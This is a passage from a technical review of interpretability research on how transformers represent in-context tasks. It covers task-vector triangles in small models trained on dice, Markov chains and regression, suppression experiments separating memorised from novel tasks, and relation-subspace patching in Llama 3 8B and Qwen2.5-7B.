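The same method works in the other two worlds. For Markov chains, the numbers to multiply are the transition probabilities, so the first symbol gives no information about the task. For regression, the posterior depends on the total squared error of each task's predictions so far. At this world's noise level, a task whose total is larger by 1 is only about 0.14 times as probable.

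### Four properties of the hidden states

Yan and colleagues tested four properties of the hidden states, numbered P0 to P3, each stricter than the one before.

P0 is stability in long contexts. Once a sequence is long enough, the task and the current token should almost completely determine the hidden state. For example, two long sequences of rolls from the same die that both end in a four should produce nearly the same state, whatever the earlier rolls were. As predicted, task and token left less than a tenth of the variation unexplained in all three worlds, and at most 2.5 per cent for dice.

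P1 adds that task and token contribute separately, as in the earlier formula h ≈ μ + θ + ν. This held well for dice, where the interaction between task and token never exceeded 1.3 per cent of the explained variation. It held only in the early and middle layers of the Markov model. The interaction there was 1.9 per cent at layer 2, 12.5 per cent at layer 3 and 42 per cent at layer 4. (The layers are numbered from 0 to 5.)

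Under P2, when the context is too short to settle the task, the task part of the state should be a mixture of task vectors inside the triangle. Such mixtures fitted the states closely in most layers and positions, with R² near 1, but R² levelled off at 0.60 and 0.52 in the last two layers of the Markov model. The fitted formula also includes the token vectors, which explain much of the variation by themselves, so a high R² is weaker evidence than it appears. At layer 3 of the Markov model, R² reached 0.90 with the real task vectors and 0.58 with random vectors of the same length.

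P3, which requires the coefficients to equal the posterior, is the most important property for editing. P2 alone would allow the state to lie anywhere in the triangle as the context grows, whereas P3 fixes its position after every token. In the two-dice example, the task part of the state after 6, 2, 6 should lie 84 per cent of the way from B's task vector to A's. At the start of a sequence, all tasks are equally likely, so the state should be at the centre.

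The coefficients followed the posterior in all three worlds. At layer 3 of the Markov model, the largest coefficient and the largest posterior probability belonged to the same task at almost every position. A regression on the coefficients predicted the posterior with an R² of 0.98 on held-out data. The match remained close when the researchers left out the step that sets negative weights to zero, so that step did not produce it.

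The coefficients matched the posterior even more closely in the last layers than in the middle layers, although P1 and P2 fail in the last layers of the Markov and regression models. This is possible because the coefficients describe only the task part of the hidden state, which can follow the posterior even when much of the rest no longer fits the formula. Yan and colleagues therefore limit their claims to a band of middle layers, and made the Markov edit at layer 3.

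### Imposing random mixtures

A coefficient could follow the posterior without affecting the output. To test for an effect, the researchers applied the edit from the previous section with random target coefficients α*. If the coefficients control the prediction, the output should correspond to α*, whichever task generated the sequence.

The target output is a weighted average of the three tasks' own predictions:

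target = Σ α*ₖ × (prediction of task k after the current token)

With only the two dice and α* = (0.2, 0.8), the target probability of a six is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.167 = 0.23. For Markov chains, the target also depends on the current symbol, which selects the row in each table. The edit can succeed there only if the orthogonal remainder still carries the current symbol, so the Markov experiment tests both the preserved and replaced parts of the state.

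To compare the output with the target, the researchers used the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With p for the target probabilities and q for the model's, it is

KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

summed over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that the model, after the rolls 6, 2, 6, gives a six its correct probability of 0.45 and divides the rest equally among the other faces. The target for α* = (0.2, 0.8) gives a six 0.23, and the KL divergence between the two is about 0.10. A regression model outputs a number instead of probabilities, so its score is the root-mean-square difference from the target.

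| World | Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased dice | KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Markov chains | KL divergence | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Linear regression | Root-mean-square error | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The edit removed almost three-quarters of the divergence for dice and Markov chains and about 60 per cent of the error for regression, but the remaining errors are not negligible. In the two-dice example, a KL divergence of 0.03 would correspond to giving a six a probability of about 0.35 (or 0.14) when the target is 0.23. Regression is the least precise of the three. With tasks drawn as they were here, its targets have a typical size of about 1.7, so an error of 1.1 is still large.

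Some of the remaining error may come from attention, because each position receives its own random mixture and heads in later layers can attend to earlier positions with different coefficients. Yan and colleagues also prove that two more transformer layers could convert such a state into the mixture prediction, though they do not show that trained models use this construction.

### Blending tasks or choosing one

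The later layers might select the task with the largest coefficient and predict as if that task were certain, rather than blending the tasks. With α* = (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), such a model would use only task 1 and leave out the 60 per cent of the weight on tasks 2 and 3.

Yan and colleagues calculated this rule's predictions from the true probabilities for every task, without running a transformer, which gives the rule an advantage over the edited model. Even so, for Markov chains its KL divergence from the target was 0.092, compared with 0.062 for the edited model. The rule was accurate near the corners of the triangle, where one task has nearly all the weight, but much less accurate towards the middle. The edited models had low error throughout the triangle in all three worlds, which is what blending would produce.

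The comparison with the unedited model cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that the edit only makes the model less certain. Late in a sequence the model has usually identified the task, so its unedited state sits near a corner of the triangle. A randomly chosen target is usually closer to the middle than to that corner. Making the model less certain would therefore bring its output closer to the target on average, even if the output did not respond to α* at all.

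### The same plane with different corners

In the next set of controls, the researchers repeated the Markov experiment with 10,000 new random targets and with task vectors that span the same plane but point to the wrong places in it. The projector depends only on the plane, so every version removes the same task part and keeps the same remainder. The versions differ only in which point of the plane stands for which mixture.

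Suppose the target is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the first two task vectors are swapped, the edit puts the state where the correct coefficients are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Shifting all three by one position gives every task a weight meant for another. A rotation can also push states outside the triangle. In an equilateral triangle, rotating the corners by 60 degrees moves the state for pure task 1 to coefficients of about (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) or (0.67, −0.33, 0.67), depending on the direction.

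Yan and colleagues measured the KL divergences below. The middle column is a calculation of the average squared distance by which each version misplaces the coefficients, assuming targets spread evenly over an equilateral triangle. The real triangle is slightly irregular.

| Task vectors used | Expected error in the coefficients | KL divergence from target |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.062 |
| Rotated by 30 degrees | 0.04 | 0.075 |
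| Rotated by 60 degrees | 0.17 | 0.112 |
| Two swapped | 0.33 | 0.143 |
| Randomly rotated (12 draws) | 0.33 | 0.143 ± 0.055 |
| All three relabelled | 0.50 | 0.198 |
| No edit | – | 0.233 |

The KL divergence rises almost linearly with the error in the coefficients, by roughly 0.03 for every additional 0.1 of error. This is strong evidence that the output depends on the state's position in the plane, and that this position has the meaning the task vectors assign to it. If only the span mattered, all the edited versions would have had about the same KL divergence.

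The swapped and relabelled versions are also evidence that the edit does more than make the model less certain. Swapping labels doesn't change how often the edit puts a state near the middle of the triangle, because the random targets aren't biased towards any task. If the edit worked only by reducing certainty, it would have scored about the same with wrong labels as with correct ones. Instead, the divergence more than doubled with two labels swapped and more than tripled with all three wrong.

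Even the worst version did better than no edit, probably because a wrongly labelled mixture is still closer to the average target than a corner is. The fall from 0.233 to 0.062 therefore overstates the benefit of placing the corners correctly, since random rotations achieved about half of that fall. The fairest measure of that benefit is the difference between 0.062 and the scores of the misplaced versions.

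Another control used random vectors outside the task plane, and the divergence barely changed, from 0.231 to 0.223. In a space of 128 dimensions, a few random vectors are almost at right angles to any given plane, so this edit leaves the real task component nearly intact. It is close to a matched-rank control, which makes the same edit in an unrelated subspace of equal dimension. The small change indicates that the choice of plane matters, while the rotated and relabelled versions show that positions within the plane matter too. To test separately whether the model needs the plane to perform the three tasks, Yan and colleagues suppressed it.

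### Four ways to find the corners

The task vectors in these experiments are class means, the centred averages described in the previous section. If another reasonable method found different corners, the results might depend on the choice of estimator. Yan and colleagues compared class means with three alternatives at layer 3 of the Markov model.

Diagonal linear discriminant analysis (LDA) starts from the same class means and rescales each entry according to how much it varies within a task. The resulting vectors pointed in nearly the same directions as the class means, with cosines of at least 0.94, and gave nearly identical coefficients.

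The other two estimators find the corners without task labels. Both begin with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. K-means clustering then sorts the states into three groups, which provide the corners. The researchers then used labels to match each group to a task, and every group contained sequences from only one task.

One PCA method accounts for the current token before computing the main directions. It performed as well as class means, reducing the KL divergence to 0.063. This method finds the triangle's corners without labels, so the triangle must already be present in the hidden states. The other PCA method pools the states across all tokens, and its edit reduced the divergence only to 0.093. Tokens cause about as much variation as tasks at this layer, so the main directions in the pooled data mix the two.

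This weakness was more serious in a model also trained on 64 rare tasks. The largest coefficient from pooled PCA matched the most likely of the three main tasks at only 51 per cent of positions, compared with 99 per cent when the method accounted for the token first. Someone using pooled PCA could easily conclude that the model had no clear task coefficients.

The largest coefficient on the random vectors matched the most likely task at 72 per cent of positions, far above the one-third expected by guessing, even though editing along those vectors did almost nothing. States from different tasks form such distinct groups that even a poorly chosen set of directions can partly separate them. The ability to read a task from a set of directions is therefore poor evidence that the model uses them.

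### Larger models and natural text

Using artificial data makes these tests unusually clean but limits the conclusions they support. Researchers can calculate the target outputs only because they created the data and know every probability in it. The models are also tiny, and the edits involve only three tasks. Yan and colleagues also examined pretrained language models, but they did not make this edit in them.

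In all three worlds, once the task is known, earlier tokens add nothing to the prediction beyond what the current token or input provides. The posterior over tasks is therefore all a model has to retain from the context, and three coefficients can represent it fully. Other data can require a model to retain much more. In a language of nested brackets, for example, the next bracket depends on the whole sequence of brackets so far, and the four properties no longer hold.

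Natural text is harder still because it varies in many other ways. Jerpelea tested an intermediate case by hiding an artificial variable in ordinary-looking text. Jerpelea had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the documents and tried to read the posterior over the eight directions from its hidden states.

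The best layer gave an R² of 0.49, far below the 0.98 in the small Markov model. The readout identified the active direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer with full access to the process that generated the text. Jerpelea also trained a control model on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving to a neighbour. The control reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test documents, so most of the fit did not depend on learning how the directions follow one another. The experiment supports posterior tracking in more natural text, but Jerpelea only read the trained model's states and did not edit them.

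In an ordinary pretrained model, researchers do not know which hidden variables to look for. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes among features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many candidate features. The search produced 13 candidate shapes. In five, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, on at least some of the data.

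Steering gave weaker evidence. Levinson moved states towards particular corners and had another language model judge whether the text changed as expected. The highest score was 0.419, for a candidate whose corners seemed to correspond to grammatical person. Three groups of randomly chosen features scored between 0.150 and 0.358 under the same procedure, and no other real candidate scored above 0.358.

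## Suppressing the task subspace and suppressing directions outside it

Moving a state around the triangle changes which mixture of tasks a small transformer predicts, but it doesn't show whether the model needs the plane to perform those tasks, or how it handles a task with no corner in the triangle. To study both questions, Yan and colleagues trained new models on many more tasks and then suppressed different parts of their hidden states.

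### Common, rare and novel tasks

The new models also learn dice, Markov chains or regression problems, but each now trains on three common tasks and up to 1,024 rare ones. Ninety per cent of the training sequences come from the common tasks and the rest from the rare ones. With 1,024 rare tasks, the Markov model trains on more than a million sequences from each common task and about 375 from each rare one. For each test batch, the researchers draw novel tasks from the same random source as the training tasks. The models never train on these novel tasks.

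A model that has memorised its training tasks can work out which of them fits the context, using the posterior from the previous section. Yan and colleagues call this Bayesian task retrieval. A model can also estimate the task directly from the context, without any memorised tasks, which they call extrapolative task learning. For dice, this only takes counting. If a face has come up n times in t rolls, the best estimate of its probability is

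(n + 1) / (t + 6)

After the rolls 6, 2, 6, this formula gives another six a probability of 3/9, or 0.33. Retrieval with the two dice from the earlier example gave 0.45. The Markov formula is the same, except that it counts only the symbols that followed earlier appearances of the current symbol. For regression, the model has to fit the weights to the pairs seen so far by ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small weights.

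The researchers compared the trained models with both ideal predictors, retrieval and extrapolative learning. With four rare tasks, the Markov model's KL divergence from retrieval was about 60 times smaller than its divergence from extrapolative learning. With 1,024 rare tasks, it was about 20 times larger. The two divergences were equal at roughly 150 rare tasks.

A shortage of data for each rare task seems to cause this switch, since adding rare tasks divides the same 10 per cent of the data more finely. When the researchers kept each rare task's share of the data constant, the Markov model still favoured retrieval with 256 rare tasks, though less strongly than with 64. Widening the hidden state from 32 to 512 numbers also moved the switch from about 32 rare tasks to nearly 400, presumably because a wider model can memorise more.

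*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) had already found such a threshold. Below it, transformers matched the Bayesian predictor for their training tasks and could not solve new ones. Above it, they departed from that predictor and could solve new tasks. This switch may not be permanent. The 2023 paper claimed that training beyond the threshold only brings a model closer to the general solution. According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), the model also keeps approaching the memorising solution, and with 256 or 512 tasks it does so faster than it approaches the general one.

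The novel tasks here are also fairly easy, because they belong to the same family as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes a harder test, in which linear tasks are points on a sphere and the training tasks cover only a cap around one pole. Transformers could solve tasks from the opposite side only when the cap reached about 120 degrees from its pole.

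### Why a plane is too small

In a model trained with no rare tasks, the states for novel tasks stay inside or near the triangle. The model represents a new die roughly as a mixture of the three it was trained on. With 1,024 rare tasks, the states for common tasks still move to their corners as the context grows, but those for novel tasks lie mostly outside the plane, so the projection R² is small. Their coefficients also fall far outside the triangle.

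Yan and colleagues prove a theorem about why this should happen. A die has five free probabilities, because the sixth follows from the rest, so possible dice form a five-dimensional family. The three common task vectors span only two dimensions. The proof counts how many distinguishable dice there are and how many distinguishable states fit in the plane:

1. Take a ball-shaped region of possible dice and choose as many as possible that differ from one another by at least a tenth of the region's radius. There are at least 10⁵, or 100,000, of them.
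2. Each die needs its own prediction. If predictions can change only gradually as the state moves, the states for different dice must also be some minimum distance apart.
3. Suppose this distance is a tenth of the radius of the disc that the states can occupy in the plane. The disc then has room for at most (1 + 2 × 10)², or 441, states.

Nearly all the states therefore have to lie off the plane. In general, the theorem says that

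largest distance from the task subspace ≥ (c − δ)/L − C/(2^(d₀/k) − 1)

where d₀ is the dimension of the family of predictions and k that of the task subspace. The model's prediction error is δ, and L is the fastest rate at which its predictions can change as the state moves. The constants c and C depend on the region of tasks and on how far apart its states lie. A large L weakens the bound, because a model whose predictions change sharply can distinguish states that are close together.

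The bound is strong only when d₀ is much larger than k. For dice, d₀/k is 2.5, so the last term is about a fifth of C, which could make the bound negative. Yan and colleagues do not calculate the constants for their trained models, so the theorem makes it plausible that these models' states must leave the plane but does not prove it. The theorem also doesn't formally cover regression, whose outputs are continuous. It doesn't predict the direction in which the states leave, so only experiments support the finding that they leave almost at right angles.

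### Suppressing the task plane

If common tasks depend on the plane and novel tasks do not, suppressing the plane should damage only the common tasks. The edit is the worked example's h − γPh, with P built from the three common task vectors. The strength γ was 1.5 for dice, 2 for regression and 2.5 for Markov chains, all above 1, so the edit reverses the task part instead of only deleting it.

Suppose the state is at the corner for task 1 and the mean has no component in the plane. With γ = 1.5 the coefficients go from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0.5, 0.5), and with γ = 2.5 they go to (−0.67, 0.83, 0.83). The later layers then receive evidence against the correct task.

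The researchers measure the damage as a percentage of the in-context gain, which is the amount by which context lowers the model's loss. At 100 per cent, the edit cancels the whole benefit of the context. Above that, the model predicts worse than it would with no context.

The two dice from the previous section show how easily this can happen. Suppose die A, which favours sixes, is in use. The average loss per roll is 1.557 for a model that gives both dice equal probability and 1.498 for one that gives die A a probability of 1, so the gain is 0.059. A model that gives the fair die a probability of 1 has a loss of 1.792, which is 0.294 more than with the correct die, or about 500 per cent of the gain. A figure of 200 per cent therefore means that the edit has pushed the model towards a wrong inference, not that the plane contains twice the information the model gained from context.

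### Suppressing directions outside the plane

To find out what novel tasks depend on, the researchers searched the rest of the hidden state for directions whose suppression does the most damage. They did this separately at each layer, with the model's weights frozen:

1. They estimated the task vectors and the vectors for the current token, and excluded the directions these span from the search. Every prediction for a Markov chain needs the current symbol, for example, so suppressing it would damage all tasks alike. About 120 of the 128 dimensions remained.
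2. Within these dimensions they started from a few random directions, six for dice and Markov chains and two for regression. They adjusted the directions by gradient ascent to raise the loss on rare tasks as far as possible. The search used no sequences from common tasks.
3. They suppressed the resulting directions in new sequences from common and novel tasks, with γ = 2.5 for dice and Markov chains and γ = 2 for regression.
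4. As a matched-rank control, they suppressed the same number of random directions outside the task plane with the same γ.

Rare tasks can replace novel ones during the search because a model trained on many rare tasks cannot memorise each one and has to infer them from context, as it does with novel tasks.

The table gives the percentage of the in-context gain that each edit removed, averaged over a band of middle layers.

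| World | Layers | Task plane suppressed: common tasks | Task plane suppressed: novel tasks | Outside directions suppressed: common tasks | Outside directions suppressed: novel tasks | Random directions suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased dice | 1–4 | 211.1 | 12.1 | 4.0 | 95.8 | 2.9 |
| Markov chains | 2–4 | 132.0 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 99.6 | 3.0 |
| Linear regression | 9–12 | 83.6 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 85.4 | 1.9 |

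This pattern is a double dissociation, in which each of two edits damages one ability and largely spares the other. The task-plane edit alone would be weaker evidence, because common tasks might simply be more fragile than novel ones, but the other edit has the opposite effect. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) reached a compatible conclusion using a small transformer trained on a different artificial task. They found that the parts of the network that memorise and the parts that generalise can be treated as largely independent.

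The large loss on novel tasks is partly a result of the method, because the search selected outside directions that damage rare tasks, which are similar to the novel ones. The small loss on common tasks is more surprising and more informative, since the search used no common-task data. Protecting the task plane made a small loss more likely but did not guarantee it, because the model could also have used directions outside the plane for common tasks.

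The search did much better than random directions, but this control is easy to beat because six random directions out of about 120 contain on average only a twentieth of the part of the state outside the task subspace. A stricter control would use directions that contain as much of the state as the optimised ones.

Yan and colleagues report no random control for the task plane, so the results do not show how much performance on the common tasks would fall if the same over-subtraction reversed two other directions. The earlier experiment with random task vectors is somewhat reassuring because editing along them barely changed the output. The small loss on novel tasks also shows that the edit does not simply break the model. However, novel-task states have only a small component in the plane, so the edit changes them less.

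Every γ in the table is above 1, so the table provides little evidence about plain deletion. In a related test on Markov chains with eight symbols, the researchers deleted only the most damaging outside direction. The loss on novel tasks rose by at most 0.031, compared with 0.0001 for random directions. Suppressing six optimised directions with γ = 2.5 in the same setting raised the loss by 0.16 to 0.44, depending on the layer. The selective effect therefore persists without over-subtraction, but it is far smaller, partly because the edit removes one direction instead of six.

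### New seeds and fixed layers

Yan and colleagues chose the layers in the table partly because the edits were most selective there, which could exaggerate the result. They therefore repeated the dice and Markov experiments with the same layers fixed in advance and all data redrawn under three new random seeds. This time the Markov model had 4,096 rare tasks. Suppressing the plane removed 177 ± 8 per cent of the gain on common dice tasks and 130 ± 23 per cent on common Markov tasks, and left novel tasks largely intact. Suppressing the outside directions again removed a large part of the gain on novel tasks, and the random control stayed near 3 per cent. The double dissociation appeared with every seed. They did not repeat the regression experiment.

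The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern because some of the reported figures conflict. In the layer-by-layer results for regression, suppressing the outside directions removes 130 to 175 per cent of the novel-task gain at layers 9 to 12, yet the reported average over those layers is 85.4 per cent. For Markov chains, suppressing the plane removes 0 to 1 per cent of the novel-task gain at layers 2 to 4 in one set of results and 13.1 per cent in the other.

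The dissociation also depends on depth. In the first five layers of the regression model, suppressing the outside directions removed about 95 to 253 per cent of the gain on common tasks too. Yan and colleagues think these layers compute statistics needed for all tasks. The edits also lose their selectivity in the last layers.

### Right angles in 128 dimensions

The outside directions in the table are at right angles to the task plane by construction. To test whether the model itself handles novel tasks separately from that plane, the researchers searched the Markov model with 1,024 rare tasks for the two directions that most affect the loss on novel tasks. They excluded no directions, so the search could have ended inside the task plane.

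The other plane ended almost at right angles to the task plane, but that alone proves little, because two random planes in 128 dimensions are also nearly at right angles. The researchers measured overlap by projecting vectors from the other plane onto the task plane and averaging the share of squared length that remained. The overlap is 1 if the planes coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal. For random planes, the expected value is 2/128, or about 0.016, and 95 per cent of 2,000 random draws fell between roughly 0.002 and 0.043.

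The overlap between the two planes was 0.145 at layer 0 and 0.079 at layer 1, well above chance. At layers 2 to 5 it was between 0.004 and 0.025, which is no different from chance. Chance-level overlap could mean that training separated the planes or that nothing ever aligned them.

Checkpoints from earlier in training help decide between these explanations. At a middle layer, the overlap was between 0.08 and 0.14 from step 15 to step 3,000, five to nine times the chance value. It then fell to between 0.014 and 0.026 as the model switched to extrapolative learning. If the separation were left over from the random starting weights, the overlap would have been at chance level throughout. Yan and colleagues suggest that training pushes information about novel tasks out of the plane because later layers read the plane as a posterior over common tasks, and the extra information would disturb predictions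 for those tasks.

A low overlap is not a sign that a model has switched to extrapolative learning. With 64 rare tasks, the Markov model still relied mainly on retrieval, yet by the end of training its overlaps at layers 2 to 5 were just as low, between 0.004 and 0.018. The training history and the suppression results together give stronger evidence for separate subspaces, since suppressing random directions does almost nothing.

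The separation is also incomplete. In the model with 1,024 rare tasks, the transition frequencies of a novel sequence predicted its position in the task plane with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.05 for its position along random directions outside the plane. Position in the plane apparently still reflects which common tasks a novel task resembles, although the directions that matter most for the model's predictions lie outside it.

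### What the outside directions encode

To find out what the optimised directions encode, the researchers tried to predict the state's position along them from simple statistics of the context. For dice, they used the log frequencies of the six faces so far, the current roll and the position in the sequence. Together, these gave an R² of 0.83 to 0.94 at every layer. In the first layer, the current roll was the best single predictor, with an R² of 0.81. The protection step covered only about nine-tenths of the token directions, so some information about the current roll remained available to the search. By the last layer, the R² for the current roll had fallen to 0.14, while the R² for the frequencies had risen from 0.35 to 0.88. One would expect this order if the model first registers each roll and then adds it to a running count.

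In the regression model, the two directions appear to encode the predicted output for the current input rather than the task. This prediction, x·ŵ, reached an R² of 0.76 at layer 9 and 0.83 at layer 12, while the estimated weights ŵ, which describe the task, had an R² near zero throughout. Suppressing the directions therefore removes something close to the answer. The weights may well be stored elsewhere in the state, since the search allowed only two directions, too few for six weights. For dice, the distinction does not apply, because the running frequencies both describe the die and predict the next roll.

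The researchers then suppressed only the part of the outside directions that these statistics could predict. For dice the damage was almost the same as before, and for regression it was similar at every layer except layer 4. In the Markov model, the relevant statistic is how often each symbol has followed the current one. It had an R² of about 0.75 at the last layer, and suppressing the predictable part at layers 4 and 5 removed 65 to 85 per cent of the gain, close to the effect of suppressing all the outside directions.

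In the first three Markov layers, the same statistics explained almost nothing, with a combined R² of 0.01 to 0.04. At layer 1, suppressing the full set of directions removed 115 to 123 per cent of the gain on novel and rare tasks, while suppressing the predictable part removed about 10 per cent. The gain clearly depends on those early directions, but what they encode is unknown.

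## Replacing the inferred relation or addition rule in Llama 3 8B

In a pretrained language model, a complete switch between tasks is much easier to check than a mixture of tasks. If an edit changes the task from "give the capital" to "give the official language", the answer for Poland should change from "Warsaw" to "Polish". Two experiments test such switches in Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. One switches between factual relations, and the other between rules that add a fixed number.

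### Thirty-four relations and a fitted subspace

Tang and colleagues took 34 relations from CounterFact, a dataset of facts such as countries and their capitals. They tested 90 queries per relation, each preceded by 12 worked examples. In the clean context, all 12 examples follow the same relation. The corrupted context breaks this consistency, for instance by shuffling the answers among the examples.

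To find a subspace, the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token after layer 30. They paired each state with a target vector, which was the unembedding vector for the first token of the correct answer. With the states of n clean prompts as the rows of a matrix H and the targets as the rows of Y, they computed the cross-covariance

C = HᵀY / n

Each entry of C is the average product of one entry of the state and one entry of the target. A singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks C into pairs of directions, one in hidden-state space and one in target space, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the two are associated. The researchers kept the smallest number of pairs whose squared singular values made up 98 per cent of the total. The hidden-state directions of those pairs are the columns of a matrix U, and the projector is P = UUᵀ, which needs no correction for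 overlap because the columns are orthonormal.

The threshold kept 68 to 73 of the 4,096 directions, less than 2 per cent. That number depends on the method as well as the model. It fell from 69 to about 61 as the researchers used more data, and a lower threshold would have given a smaller subspace. The method doesn't produce task vectors or coefficients, so the edits that follow copy values from another run.

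### Restoring the relation

The main test is the transplant from the worked example, with the clean run as the source:

r_edited = r_corr + P(r_clean − r_corr)

Without the edit, Llama 3 8B answered 40.0 per cent of queries correctly. With clean examples it answered 66.0 per cent, so corruption cost 26 points. Patching the whole state brought accuracy back to 65.5 per cent, and patching only a 73-dimensional subspace brought it to 60.5 per cent. The recovery rate is the share of the lost accuracy that the patch restores:

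(60.5 − 40.0) / (66.0 − 40.0) = 20.5 / 26.0 = 78.8 per cent

Patching the other 4,023 dimensions left accuracy unchanged at 40.0 per cent. Patching the subspace alone raised it by 20.5 points, while patching the whole state raised it by 25.5. The other dimensions apparently contain something that helps only when the subspace also has the right content, though the five-point gap may be partly noise. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.5 per cent, which suggests that they come from about 200 test prompts rather than all 3,060. Each would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

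Tang and colleagues describe the 40.0 per cent baseline as both "corrupted" and "zero-shot" (without examples). It is more likely the corrupted run, because the patch formula, the recovery formula and the list of conditions all refer to that run. Twelve examples with shuffled answers still show the format, and if the answers were shuffled within a relation, they also show that the answers are all capitals or all languages. The model could then infer much of the relation from the corrupted examples, and the patch would supply only the rest.

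In a separate test, the researchers started from prompts without examples. They recorded how 1 to 12 examples changed the layer-30 state, then added either the subspace part or the rest of that change to the run without examples. As the number of examples grew, accuracy rose from 51 to about 66 per cent with the subspace part added, and from 55 to 75 per cent for the full model with examples in its prompt. Adding the rest of the change gave 39 per cent with one example and 58 per cent with 12. The directions outside the subspace therefore also carry considerable task information, and the recovery of 0 per cent applies only to the first test.

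### Swapping one relation for another

Tang and colleagues chose entities that take part in two relations. They ran the model on an entity with examples of one relation and inserted the layer-30 state from a run on the same entity with examples of the other. Replacing the whole state produced the second relation's answer in 76.0 per cent of cases in one direction and 64.0 per cent in the other. The model scored 75.0 and 64.0 per cent on those relations with ordinary examples, so the swap worked about as well as changing the prompt.

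They then limited the swap to subspaces of equal dimension:

| Subspace replaced | Answers that follow the inserted relation |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Fitted to these relations | 58.8% |
| Random | 2.3% |
| Fitted to unrelated relations | 3.3% |

The random subspace is again a weak control because it contains, on average, only 1.8 per cent of the squared difference between two states. The unrelated subspace is a better control because the same procedure produced it from real states. Editing it failed to redirect the output, which shows that not every subspace fitted to answers at this layer can do so.

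### A second model and a choice of language

Tang and colleagues repeated both tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, at its 27th layer. They also gave Llama 3 8B a more abstract rule to infer, the language of the answer. The prompts listed English words with translations, such as "water → eau", and never named a language. The unedited run had Spanish examples, and the patch came from a run with French examples. This table gives accuracy in per cent, with accuracy on the French answers in the last column:

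| Condition | Llama 3 8B, relations | Qwen2.5-7B, relations | Llama 3 8B, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 40.0 | 32.5 | about 0 |
| Clean examples | 66.0 | 57.0 | 73.0 |
| Whole state patched | 65.5 | 57.0 | 52.6 |
| Subspace patched | 60.5 | 53.0 | 29.6 |
| Other dimensions patched | 40.0 | 21.0 | 0.7 |
| Dimension of subspace | 73 of 4,096 | 45 of 3,584 | 92 of 4,096 |

In Qwen, the subspace recovered 83.7 per cent of the gap, slightly more than in Llama. Patching the other dimensions made the model perform worse than no patch. Swapping relations through the subspace succeeded in 59.0 and 56.0 per cent of cases, compared with 69.0 and 61.0 per cent for whole states.

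The subspace recovered only 40.5 per cent of the gap on the language task, yet swaps between French and Spanish through the same subspace succeeded 66.7 and 65.3 per cent of the time. These results are hard to reconcile because a swap towards French appears to be the same edit as the patch. Even when whole states were replaced, the success rate was 72.0 per cent in one test and 52.6 per cent in the other. The language result supports the general pattern, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

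### The regression theory behind the subspace

Tang and colleagues derive their expectation of a small subspace from linear regression. In their theory the inputs have many dimensions, but tasks differ only in how the output depends on r of them. Write z for an input's coordinates along those r directions. The researchers prove that the prediction of ridge regression then splits exactly into two parts:

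prediction = z·β̂ + leakage

Here β̂ is the estimate that regression on the r relevant coordinates alone would give. Leakage arises when the regression puts weight on irrelevant coordinates because they happen to correlate with relevant ones in the examples. If relevant and irrelevant coordinates are uncorrelated in general, both the error in β̂ and the leakage shrink as the number of examples grows. Their leading terms depend on r rather than the total number of dimensions, although leakage also grows with the scale of the irrelevant inputs.

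These theorems are about regression. Tang and colleagues treat the extension to a transformer's hidden states as a hypothesis, which they test by patching. The theory recovers the relevant directions by computing a cross-covariance for each task and multiplying it by the inverse of the input covariance. On Llama, they instead pool all prompts and leave out the inverse, so directions in which the hidden states vary a lot have more influence on the result.

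### Does layer 30 hold the task or the answer?

Layer 30 is near the end of the model, so the state there may already contain the answer, as late states in GPT2-Medium did. Patching that state would then restore the right output whether or not the subspace encodes the relation. Any subspace patch also risks working through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use, which is a separate problem.

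The patching and swapping tests cannot show whether the subspace holds the relation or the answer, because the inserted state always comes from a run on the same query. A test that could separate them would take the state from "Italy →" with examples of capitals and insert it into "Poland →" with examples of languages. The model should answer "Warsaw" if the subspace holds the relation and "Rome" if it holds the answer. Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by taking their vector from a dummy query. Tang and colleagues report no test with a different query for layer 30, so the 58.8 per cent is good evidence that a few late directions determine the output but much weaker evidence that those directions encode a relation.

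The dimension of the subspace also suggests that it encodes answers, although Tang and colleagues say their procedure isolates relation-level directions from the details of each entity. If the target vectors depended only on the relation, Y would have only 34 different rows, and C could have at most 34 nonzero singular values. The threshold kept 68 to 73 in Llama and 45 in Qwen, so the subspace must include directions that separate answers within a relation, such as Paris from Rome. The evidence is even clearer in the language task, where the two rules would need at most two directions and the procedure kept 92.

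Other results in the paper fit either a code for the task or a code for answers. Tang and colleagues computed silhouette scores for five relations written in three prompt formats. These scores are near 1 when points lie close to their own group and far from others, and near 0 when groups overlap. When states were grouped by relation, the score was 0.411 inside the subspace, 0.112 for whole states and 0.022 outside the subspace. When they were grouped by format, the corresponding scores were −0.007, 0.129 and 0.173. Inside the subspace, then, states cluster by relation but not by format. A code for answers would produce the same pattern, because the answer to a query doesn't depend on the format, and the answers within a relation are similar words, such as the names of capitals.

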